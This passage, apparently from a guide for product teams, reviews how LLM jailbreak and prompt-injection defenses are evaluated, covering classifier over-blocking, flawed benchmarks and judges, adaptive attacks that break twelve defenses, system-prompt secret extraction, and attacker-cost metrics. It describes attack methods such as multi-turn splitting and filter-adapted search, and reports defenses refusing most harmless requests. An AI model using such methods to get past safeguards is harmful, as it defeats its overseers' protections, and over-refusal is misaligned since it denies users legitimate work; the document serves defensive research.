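A blocked request can still get an answer, though a weaker one. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers stop a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found in early data that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a news report. If 5% of sessions were affected, a typical session had 20 requests, and blocks occurred at random, about 0.25% of requests would be blocked.

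Switching to a fallback model can still give legitimate users worse results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them measures the safeguards' effect directly. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out from Anthropic's own results that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Cybersecurity safeguards caused the drop, though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the system also ran on the fallback model, so a wrongful block can leave a user with a model that is easier to attack.

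### Why developers accept wrongful blocks

Some of these blocks are deliberate. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, divides what the filters stop into work that is almost always malicious and "high risk dual use" work with legitimate defensive purposes. A filter that blocks a professional tester's work in the second category is working as intended, but the tester would still call the block a false positive, and a published error rate could include or exclude it.

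The case for blocking such requests rests on how bad a missed attack could be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering it if it is, and B the cost of blocking it if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If a harmful answer is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it is ten million times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in ten million. The 1% filter at the start of this section makes about 1,050 wrongful blocks for each attack it catches. At $2 of lost time per block, stopping one attack costs about $2,100, which is far too much to prevent an offensive poem but very little to prevent a serious step toward a biological weapon.

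The calculation overstates the filter's benefit, though, because it assumes that blocking a request prevents the harm. An attacker who rephrases the request and succeeds, or switches to an open-weight model, does the same damage with slightly more effort. The argument for the filter is strongest when the protected model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that models of this class now presented significant risks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the wide safety margin limits the damage from jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway, while the dangerous ones remain blocked.

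Another reason, according to Anthropic, was that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. The broad classifier blocked scientists whose requests a more precise one might have allowed, but everyone else got the model sooner.

Outside pressure can also raise the number of wrongful blocks. Three days after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic found that less capable models could do everything the bypass had exposed. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and, by its own account, flags more harmless requests during routine coding. By the calculation above, the additional wrongful blocks probably outweighed the benefit, but the decision was easy because the model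 was off the market until the government was satisfied.

Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained its safeguards were too broad, and it has since narrowed them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If they are, the improvement came from a better filter and not just a looser threshold. Neither percentage shows how many legitimate requests Fable still blocks, because a 55% reduction could leave 5,000 wrongful blocks a day or 50,000.

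## Checking what a defense paper's own tests show

A product team can measure a defense's delay, cost and wrongful blocks on its own traffic, but it usually starts with the tests in the defense's paper for evidence that the defense stops attacks. These tests often use a fixed list of attacks and another model to label which ones worked. Both choices can make a defense look stronger than it will be in a product.

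### From 60% to 1%

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard, a filter anyone can download, cut attack success on the model Pixtral 12B from 60% to 1%. They made one attempt at each of 100 harmful goals. When they ran the same filter against the same attacks the way a customer would have to run it, attack success fell only to 44%. The two tests differed in which text the filter received, a detail that results tables rarely show.

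To interpret the headline figure, the team needs to know which attacks the researchers used, which model they tested, who judged the answers and what the 60% represents.

The choice of attack can change how effective a defense appears. Semantic Smoothing rewords a prompt in several ways, runs the model on each version and takes a vote. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the model InternVL3, it cut attack success from 57% to 2% when the attack disguised the request as a programming task, but only from 39% to 30% when the disguise was formal logic.

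The number of tries also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack got a single answer per goal and succeeded on 31% of goals, while another got 392 answers per goal and succeeded on 89%. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better. The filter's 1% is also ambiguous, because a test with one try per goal can't distinguish between two cases. If every goal has a 1% chance per try, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will achieve about 63% of them. If one goal in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the attacker will still achieve only 1% after 100 tries.

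Some test lists also contain requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a list of supposedly prohibited questions. The test counts an answer to this request as a jailbreak, which inflates the 60% jailbreak rate, and counts it as a success when a filter blocks the request, even though that is a false positive.

A defense can reach a 1% attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests. An attack success rate therefore means little without a false positive rate from the same setup.

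### Familiar attacks

Researchers can unintentionally tune a defense to a fixed list of attacks by training on similar prompts or adjusting the threshold until the results look good. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this can matter for activation probes trained on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912.

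The probes had partly learned to recognize datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by detecting, for example, that a prompt was formatted like a corporate email. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap.

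Newer models may also refuse old attacks without a defense. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 single-message jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried each one on six open-weight models. With no defense, Phi-4 gave harmful answers to 24 and Granite 4.1 to 56. Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100, so a defense that did nothing would have had a perfect score on those four models.

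A model that refuses a familiar list of harmful requests may still be unsafe. When Pratap and colleagues spread the harmful request over four messages, DeepSeek-R1 complied in 75.7% of conversations, even with a defense running.

### Refusals by the filter and by the model

A model's own refusals can make the filter in front of it look effective. Zhang and colleagues counted the filter's refusals and the model's separately. When the filter blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message without running the model, so each refusal comes from only one of them. The filter's share is the number of requests it blocked divided by the total number of refusals.

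WildGuard was tested in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3 and Pixtral, with 100 harmful requests in each test. The table shows how the share changed depending on what WildGuard read.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
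| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 0% result occurred because WildGuard reads only text and never received the request in the image. It blocked no harmless images either, and changing its threshold would not have helped.

The 41% to 45% result is the realistic one for a disguised text attack. WildGuard produced some of the refusals, but the model produced more.

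The 99% result and the drop from 60% to 1% both come from a setting in which the filter read the original request. That can't happen in a real product, because a filter that could see the original request would already have defeated the disguise. Across both models and both kinds of disguise, WildGuard lowered attack success by 38 to 59 points when it read the original request, but by only 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had sent.

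This mistake is easy to make. The standard code for one defense has a single field for the prompt, so it can't store the attacker's version separately from the original. Zhang and colleagues checked four other sets of test code and a popular benchmark, and found that some allowed a similar mix-up. They found no other published result inflated by this error, so it isn't clear how common it is.

The filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented. When the researchers sent the 100 requests to InternVL3 as plain text, WildGuard blocked all of them, for a share of 100%. But without any filter, only 5 of those requests got harmful answers, because the model refused most of them itself. The team should therefore also ask for the same model's attack success rate without the filter.

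Differences between filters are easier to see when the model behind them refuses fewer requests. When the requests were in images, InternVL3 with Llama Guard 3 refused 91 of 100, but InternVL3 made all 91 refusals and the filter blocked nothing. With GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that can read images, the system refused all 100, and the filter blocked 99 of them. On Pixtral, which answers many more of these requests, attack success was 60% with no filter, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

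### Six defenses and their assumptions

Pratap and colleagues audited six defenses that work on the prompt or conversation. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes about attacks and predicted what would happen if that assumption were false. Most of the defenses had done well against machine-generated suffixes, but the jailbreaks in the audit were mostly ordinary sentences, such as role-play scenarios.

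| Defense | What it assumes | Average attack success, by attempt | Models with a higher rate than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% | |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | 15.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes the harmful request | 13.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking some words and having the model fill them in removes the attack | 10.7% | 1 of 6 |
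| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps honest requests intact | 16.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | 11.5% | 2 of 6 |

The results mostly matched the predictions. Erase-and-Check did equally well whether it deleted up to 10% or 50% of the prompt, because a role-play scenario has no harmful ending to delete. The perplexity measure never flagged a prompt, since the attacks read like normal English.

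Pratap and colleagues tested the sixth defense, a monitor that follows a whole conversation, against the four-message attacks. The monitor assumes that an attack looks more harmful as it goes on. It flagged 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15.1% of those that didn't, although its original paper reported a 93% defense success rate on another benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to supply the monitor's stopping rule themselves, which may partly explain the poor result.

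SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check also come with mathematical guarantees, often called certificates. A certificate can be worthless for two reasons. One is that its assumption doesn't hold for the attack, as with the role-play prompts. The other is simple arithmetic. Suppose a defense runs the model on N altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. To certify the verdict, it needs to show that more than half of all possible altered copies would agree. Even if all N copies agree, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is only

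0.025^(1/N).

To certify a majority vote, the lower end of the confidence interval for the majority answer's probability must exceed 0.5. Even when all copies agree, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a vote of five or fewer can't be certified at that level. SmoothLLM's two-copy setting may stop most suffix attacks in practice, but this method can't certify it. Extra copies don't help if the attack survives in all of them. Semantic Smoothing used seven, and 192 of 1,200 attempts still succeeded.

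In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense, attack success was higher with the defense than without it. The largest increase was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised attack success from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambling characters leaves a role-play scenario understandable but makes the request look less like the ones the model learned to refuse.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Erase-and-Check can only block a prompt, so it shouldn't be able to cause a harmful answer. Yet attack success on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with it in place. Variation between runs or mistakes by the judge most likely explain this rise, and either could also account for much of SmoothLLM's 14 points. The increase on Phi-4 was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but with 30 comparisons, one or two would probably reach that level by chance.

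The audit is still a good model for a product team, because it needs no new attacks and no access to the model's weights. Pratap and colleagues recommend four steps before deployment:

1. Write down what the defense assumes about attacks. If the paper doesn't state this, work it out from the design.
2. Do the arithmetic. Check that the number of copies could support the claimed guarantee.
3. Look for increases in attack success as well as decreases.
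4. Try at least one kind of attack that takes several messages.

Most of the audit contains no ordinary requests, so a team would have to add a test for false positives. The team should also run the undefended model two or three times to learn how much the results vary between runs.

### When a model judges the answers

Few researchers ask people to read thousands of answers, so most use a model to decide which are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such judges with human verdicts on the same 596 answers. One was a classifier built for HarmBench, and the other three were small general models prompted to act as judges. The shares below are calculated from the error rates Gao reports.

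| Judge | Answers marked harmful |
|---|---|
| People, by majority of three | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3% |

A researcher could therefore cut the reported attack success rate from 53% to 3% by changing only the judge. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general models, and larger models would probably do better. But strong judges also disagree. When Zhang and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge the same stored answers, GPT-5 nano marked 83% as harmful and GPT-5 mini marked 68%.

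Using the same judge throughout doesn't fully solve the problem, because a defense changes the answers and may change how often the judge is wrong. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α),

where t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

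Gao added a one-sentence refusal before harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. This reversed 39% to 88% of the correct verdicts from general models used as judges, but almost none of the HarmBench classifier's. A defense that accidentally taught a model to apologize before giving harmful help could therefore appear to work very well if a general model judged it.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. With the HarmBench classifier's precision of 0.835, a reported 60% becomes about 50%. This corrects for harmless answers that the judge marked as harmful, but not for harmful answers that it missed. Precision also tends to fall when harmful answers are rare, so researchers should measure it separately with and without the defense.

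The problem is worst when the defense resembles the judge. If a team uses the same model for both, the reported attack success falls to zero no matter how much harm the model misses. This is why people graded the answers in the bomb-making study. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, with people checking a sample, so a team that repeated their test with Llama Guard 3 added as an output filter would get a nearly perfect score.

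Using similar models for the filter and the judge causes a milder version of the same error. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 100 harmful answers. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and makes unrelated mistakes would find about nine of those ten. If the judge misses eight of them for the same reasons the filter did, it finds at most two, and the researchers report a miss rate of at most 2% instead of 10%.

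Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents, cites earlier work in which models from different vendors usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found shared mistakes among safety judges too. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had already marked as harmful, then tested four other judges on them. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four did little better than chance. When three of them were all wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time, so a vote among judges wouldn't have helped.

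This sample was unusually hard because it left out every answer that the first judge labeled harmless, including the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The judges would do better on a full set of answers, but the doubtful cases determine whether a defense scores 1% or 10%.

### Jailbreaks tested without filters

Fixed tests can also make attacks look too strong. Many attack papers test a model on its own, while a commercial product may filter both prompts and answers. Xin and colleagues ran published jailbreaks through a pipeline with both kinds of filter, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

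TAP, an attack in which one language model repeatedly improves prompts aimed at another, achieved 97.6% of its goals against Mistral 7B without a filter. OpenAI's moderation filter reduced that to 28.4%, but a version of TAP adapted to the filter achieved 88.3%. Among other filters, Llama Guard missed 8% of the TAP attempts on both the prompt and the answer, and InjecGuard missed 55%.

These miss rates, like the pass guardrail rate, include attempts that the model itself refused. Against GPT-4o, for example, the DeepInception attack succeeded on only 5% of goals without a filter, but OpenAI's filter missed 26% of the attempts.

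The study's main finding, that at least one filter could detect nearly every kind of attack, is also weaker than it sounds. Prompt Guard detected almost everything, but it also flagged every harmless request. It barely interfered with office tasks in Nasr and colleagues' tests, so its behavior evidently depends on the kind of text it receives. Llama Guard's results support the finding better. It caught 96% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak around them and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. That error rate would be far too high for a large chatbot, but the harmless requests were deliberately difficult, such as one for a history of bomb technology, and the rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be much lower.

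An attack's 98% success rate on a bare model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on a product with filters. The improvement a defense paper reports over that 98% is also a poor guide to how much the defense would help such a product. If the travel insurer's filter already lowers the rate to 28%, the insurer needs to know how many of the remaining attacks the new defense would stop. It could stop nearly all of them, or none if it catches only prompts the filter already blocks.

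### What a fixed test is still good for

A fixed test is much better at ruling out a defense than at proving that it works. Pratap and colleagues tested defenses against attacks not designed for those defenses. If a defense fails against prompts copied from a public forum, it won't do better against someone who studies it first. Passing proves less, because adaptive attacks have defeated defenses that did extremely well on fixed tests.

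Fixed tests also work well for measuring false positives, delay and cost, because honest users don't adapt to get around a filter. For attacks, the insurer can use Fomin's method of keeping one source of prompts entirely out of training and tuning. Fomin sees this kind of test as a complement to adaptive attacks, since it shows whether a filter can handle unfamiliar material even when nobody is trying to fool it.

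A fixed list is especially useful for detecting changes. The insurer could run the same 1,000 attacks whenever its supplier updates the model or someone changes the filter's threshold. If the number of successful attacks rises from 3 to 30, the team knows something has gone wrong and can examine the 27 new failures. The team can't use either number to predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

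## Testing against attackers who adapt

Someone who knows how a defense works has to try to break it to find out what a determined attacker would achieve. Security engineers trace this principle to an 1883 essay on military codes, in which Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The measure of a jailbreak defense is therefore how well it withstands the best attack an informed opponent can find.

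Trying many random inputs is a poor substitute for testing against an attacker who adapts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who works out what causes it can trigger it at will.

### Lessons from image classifiers

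Researchers learned to test this way on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Around 2013 they began reporting that small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier mislabel it. Many defenses followed, and attackers soon broke most of them. Some had only disrupted the gradients that standard attacks use to choose which pixels to change. The altered images that fooled the classifier still existed, and attackers found them in other ways.

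Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who build a defense to try as hard as they can to break it. They also ask attackers to stay within the defense's stated limits. If a defense is meant to stop only gibberish suffixes, a role-play prompt that gets past it doesn't count as a break, but a product team whose users write role-play prompts would still want to know about it.

Researchers who test their defenses against adaptive attacks can still miss the attacks that break them. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* described successful attacks on 13 image defenses from leading conferences, though no single strategy would have broken all of them. The teams that built those defenses had tried their own adaptive attacks, but these were incomplete.

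Nasr and colleagues think language model defenses are tested even less rigorously than image defenses were a decade ago. Most teams reuse old attack prompts or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defense. Attacks on text are also harder to automate. A simple program that uses little computing power can find attacks on image models better than any person could, but automated attacks on language models are slow and use a lot of computing power, and experts working by trial and error often do better. A thorough test therefore needs people as well as software.

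### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on twelve defenses. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, later accepted the paper. The team used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attack is GCG, the suffix method described earlier. Only RPO faced it.
- The reinforcement learning attack trains one language model to attack another. The attacker model receives the methods section of the defense's paper, and training rewards it for getting closer to success.
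- The search attack has a language model rewrite promising earlier attempts. It can query the defended system up to 800 times in each scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table compares fixed attacks with the best automated adaptive attack on each defense. Most of the rates are the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

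| Defense | Tested against | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | | 98% | |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | | 100% | |
| StruQ | Injection | | 100% | |
| MetaSecAlign | Injection | 2% | 96% | |
| DataSentinel | Injection | Near 0% | Over 80% | |
| Spotlighting | Injection | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | 21% | 95% | 69% |
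| Prompt Guard | Injection | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI's detector | Injection | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | Injection | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Injection | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | Injection | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| No defense | Injection | 30% | 100% | 75% |

In the rows from Spotlighting down, the third and fourth columns show results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MetaSecAlign is a Llama model with SecAlign training. The adaptive figure for DataSentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The table has only an adaptive figure for RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, but most of the twelve defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

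The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the search attack achieved 75% of its goals on the undefended model.

The trained defenses failed much as early image defenses had. Their training used attacks prepared in advance, and the attackers found different ones. Among image defenses, only training that kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned gave meaningful protection, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it generated. OpenAI's training against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, looks closer to that approach than Circuit Breakers does.

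MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing what task the model is given in the agent's second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack achieved 76% of its goals when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew everything about it. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 points. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defense only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Unlike an encryption key, the design of a published defense doesn't meet that standard.

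### People against automated search

The competition and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and usually a defense. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the people, because up to about 500 of them tried each scenario independently and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

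Most attempts failed, but people eventually beat every challenge. In the Spotlighting challenge, fewer than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. These per-attempt success rates are too noisy to rank the defenses. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with Prompt Guard than without it, probably because of who tried which challenge and how much practice they'd had.

Newer models resist attacks better, but they still fail more often when attackers can retry. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark, Jain, Hartmann and Li let attacker models make up to 15 attempts in each of 21 scenarios, adjusting each attempt to the previous responses. Only 0% to 1% of attacks on recent models succeeded at the first attempt, but 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded within 15. The attacker models also found different weaknesses, so three of them together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct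 successful attacks as the best one alone.

### Limits of the twelve-defense study

The study tested only two defenses against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, and neither is a filter. It therefore doesn't show how well filters withstand adaptive jailbreaks, although filters are the jailbreak defense that companies most clearly use. The bomb-making study and the adapted TAP attack on OpenAI's moderation filter provide better evidence on that.

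Other researchers have confirmed the result for Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. However, that attack alters the numbers a model uses to represent words, so a user of a closed chatbot, who has no access to the model's internals, couldn't carry it out.

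Nasr and colleagues give detailed results only for single defenses, though they write that their attacks also beat combinations of filters. A live product may combine a trained model with two or three filters and a system that bans suspicious accounts.

The attackers also had favorable conditions, and nobody suspended their accounts. The search attack had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the reinforcement learning attack used the probabilities the protected model assigned to particular words. Commercial chatbots rarely show users either of these. The researchers chose these conditions deliberately, because they wanted to find out whether each defense could be broken and left measuring the difficulty to later work. They thought a defense that can be broken by running a cluster of GPUs for a day doesn't offer real security.

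GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini in every row where both appear. Nasr and colleagues believe that attackers with a larger budget would beat it too, which is plausible but untested.

The study also left out CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent decides on its steps before it reads untrusted material. The attack would have been bound to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios, because planted text can't change a plan that already exists. These designs suit only some tasks and reduce utility, but without them the study can't support the claim that every known defense fails.

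### Protecting secrets in a system prompt

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report one defense that stopped every attack. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. They call this prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, was the model behind both the chatbot and the attacker.

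The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the responses to plan the next round. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in total. They called a leak critical at a score of 0.9, which usually meant all three secrets appeared in one response.

| Defense | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Pattern list and model screening the user's message | 39 |
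| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Labels giving the system prompt priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above defenses together | None in 500 rounds |
| Output check alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All defenses, including the output check | None in 500 rounds |

The priority labels are ordinary text in the prompt, so the result doesn't apply to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training. The difference between 39 and 49 rounds could also easily be due to chance.

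A short test would have been misleading. After 25 rounds, the defense with rules before and after the prompt had leaked only small fragments, in 0.4% of cases. Attacks on the defenses that failed typically achieved almost nothing for a long time, then suddenly succeeded. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar pattern with DataSentinel, where the attacker made little progress until it found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them.

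The output check is a few lines of application code that block any response containing text from the system prompt. It let no leaks through in repeated runs. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks in these runs, though six runs of 5,000 should make 30,000. They give three reasons for the result: the check works the same way whatever the attacker has made the model do, it always gives the same result on the same text, and it needs to recognize only a short list of known strings. A filter on the user's message has to recognize every possible way of asking for those strings.

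The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measured leaks the same way the check did, by searching for exact text. The check blocked nearly everything the scoring could have detected, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Both would have missed a secret that the model encoded or paraphrased. Using one model as both the filter and the judge creates the same problem.

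The combination without the output check leaked some wording from the prompt but no complete secret in 5,000 attacks. Its worst response scored 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30. The researchers write that only output filtering held, which understates how well this combination did. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend the company's product for verifying defenses.

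An exact check has limited use against jailbreaks, because nobody can list all the sentences that would help someone build a weapon. But some security decisions don't need a language model. The travel insurer can keep passwords out of the prompt, and its claims system can refuse to open another customer's file whatever the chatbot requests. A jailbreak might still get the chatbot to invent a story about lost luggage, but it can't change the login check.

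### Companies still offer broken defenses

These results suggest that published defenses might go unused because attackers can break them. If this were the main reason, products would include the defenses that withstand attacks and leave out those that fail.

The evidence doesn't fit that pattern well. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, and the search attack achieved 90% of the attacker's goals against it. Microsoft offers Spotlighting and Meta offers Prompt Guard, and both defenses did even worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro. CaMeL would have withstood most of the same attacks, but Wang, Li and Tian found no product that used it. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated attack had also beaten deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier from the same family.

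Almost any defense can also be called "broken." *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* points out that an attack needs to succeed only once, under favorable conditions, while people expect a defense to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the existence of a jailbreak can't explain why companies adopt some defenses and reject others.

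This evidence is incomplete. Some customers may leave Model Armor off because they doubt it works, and companies may have dropped other defenses after breaking them in private tests.

Breakability probably matters most when a defense also has major drawbacks, because weak protection reduces how much expense, delay or blocking of requests a company should accept. Spotlighting adds a few markings to the prompt, so it may be worth using even if it stops only careless attackers. MELON roughly doubles an agent's API costs, which is much harder to justify if an informed attacker can beat it 95% of the time.

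### What raising the attacker's costs achieves

A breakable defense can still be useful if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart, but the newer model took them about 40 times as long. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the time rose from about ten minutes to about seven hours.

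Companies also differ widely at any one time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026. They used known jailbreak techniques in combinations that were either random or chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

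| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Unknown, none found |

Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of breaking these models differs by more than a hundredfold. They excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so the zeros don't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would resist a patient expert. But the results show that a company can make common jailbreak techniques much less effective.

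Making jailbreaks harder to find doesn't always protect the public. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and a thousand people share it, the effort averages only 25 seconds per person. If the company notices the jailbreak, it can block it, and attackers then have to find another. Attackers can also switch to a weaker model, as Timm and colleagues warn, and better automation may reduce the expert time required.

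The value of delay therefore depends on who is attacking. Someone who wants to use the insurer's chatbot as a free writing assistant will probably give up after a few refusals. An extra afternoon of work won't stop a group planning a serious attack, but the group may be caught during that time. Suppose a monitoring system has a 2% chance of catching the attacker at each attempt. An attack that takes 13 attempts has a 77% chance of escaping notice, while one that takes 128 has only an 8% chance. AISI likewise recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Monitoring works less well if attackers can easily open new accounts or practice on a copy of the system.

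Researchers have begun to measure the attacker's costs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score that falls as the number of steps rises. But the scores in its experiments range only from 0.8 to 1, so an attack that uses its whole budget still gets at least 80% of the credit. *TRACE* (2026) uses a more informative pair of formulas:

cost per success = average effort spent on each goal / share of goals achieved

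robustness index = cost per success with the defense / cost per success without it

An index of 1 means the defense does not increase the attacker's effort. The table below applies the first formula to the search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for an attacker who gives up on a goal after 800 queries and one who gives up after 200.

| Defense | Goals achieved | Median queries to first success | Queries per success, limit of 800 | Queries per success, limit of 200 |
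|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 22 | 16 |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 21 | 72 | 34 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 111 | 44 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 119 | 45 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 373 | 128 |

The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by treating the median as an average and assuming that a limit of 200 queries doesn't lower the success rate. The second assumption is reasonable, since Nasr and colleagues found that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

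The broken defenses differ widely by this measure. Spotlighting barely slows the attacker, while Model Armor makes each success take at least three times as much effort. PIGuard's index is 29 with the higher limit and 10 with the lower one, so the result changes almost threefold depending on how long the attacker keeps trying. The index also does not account for the large loss of utility that PIGuard causes.

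### A test the insurer could run

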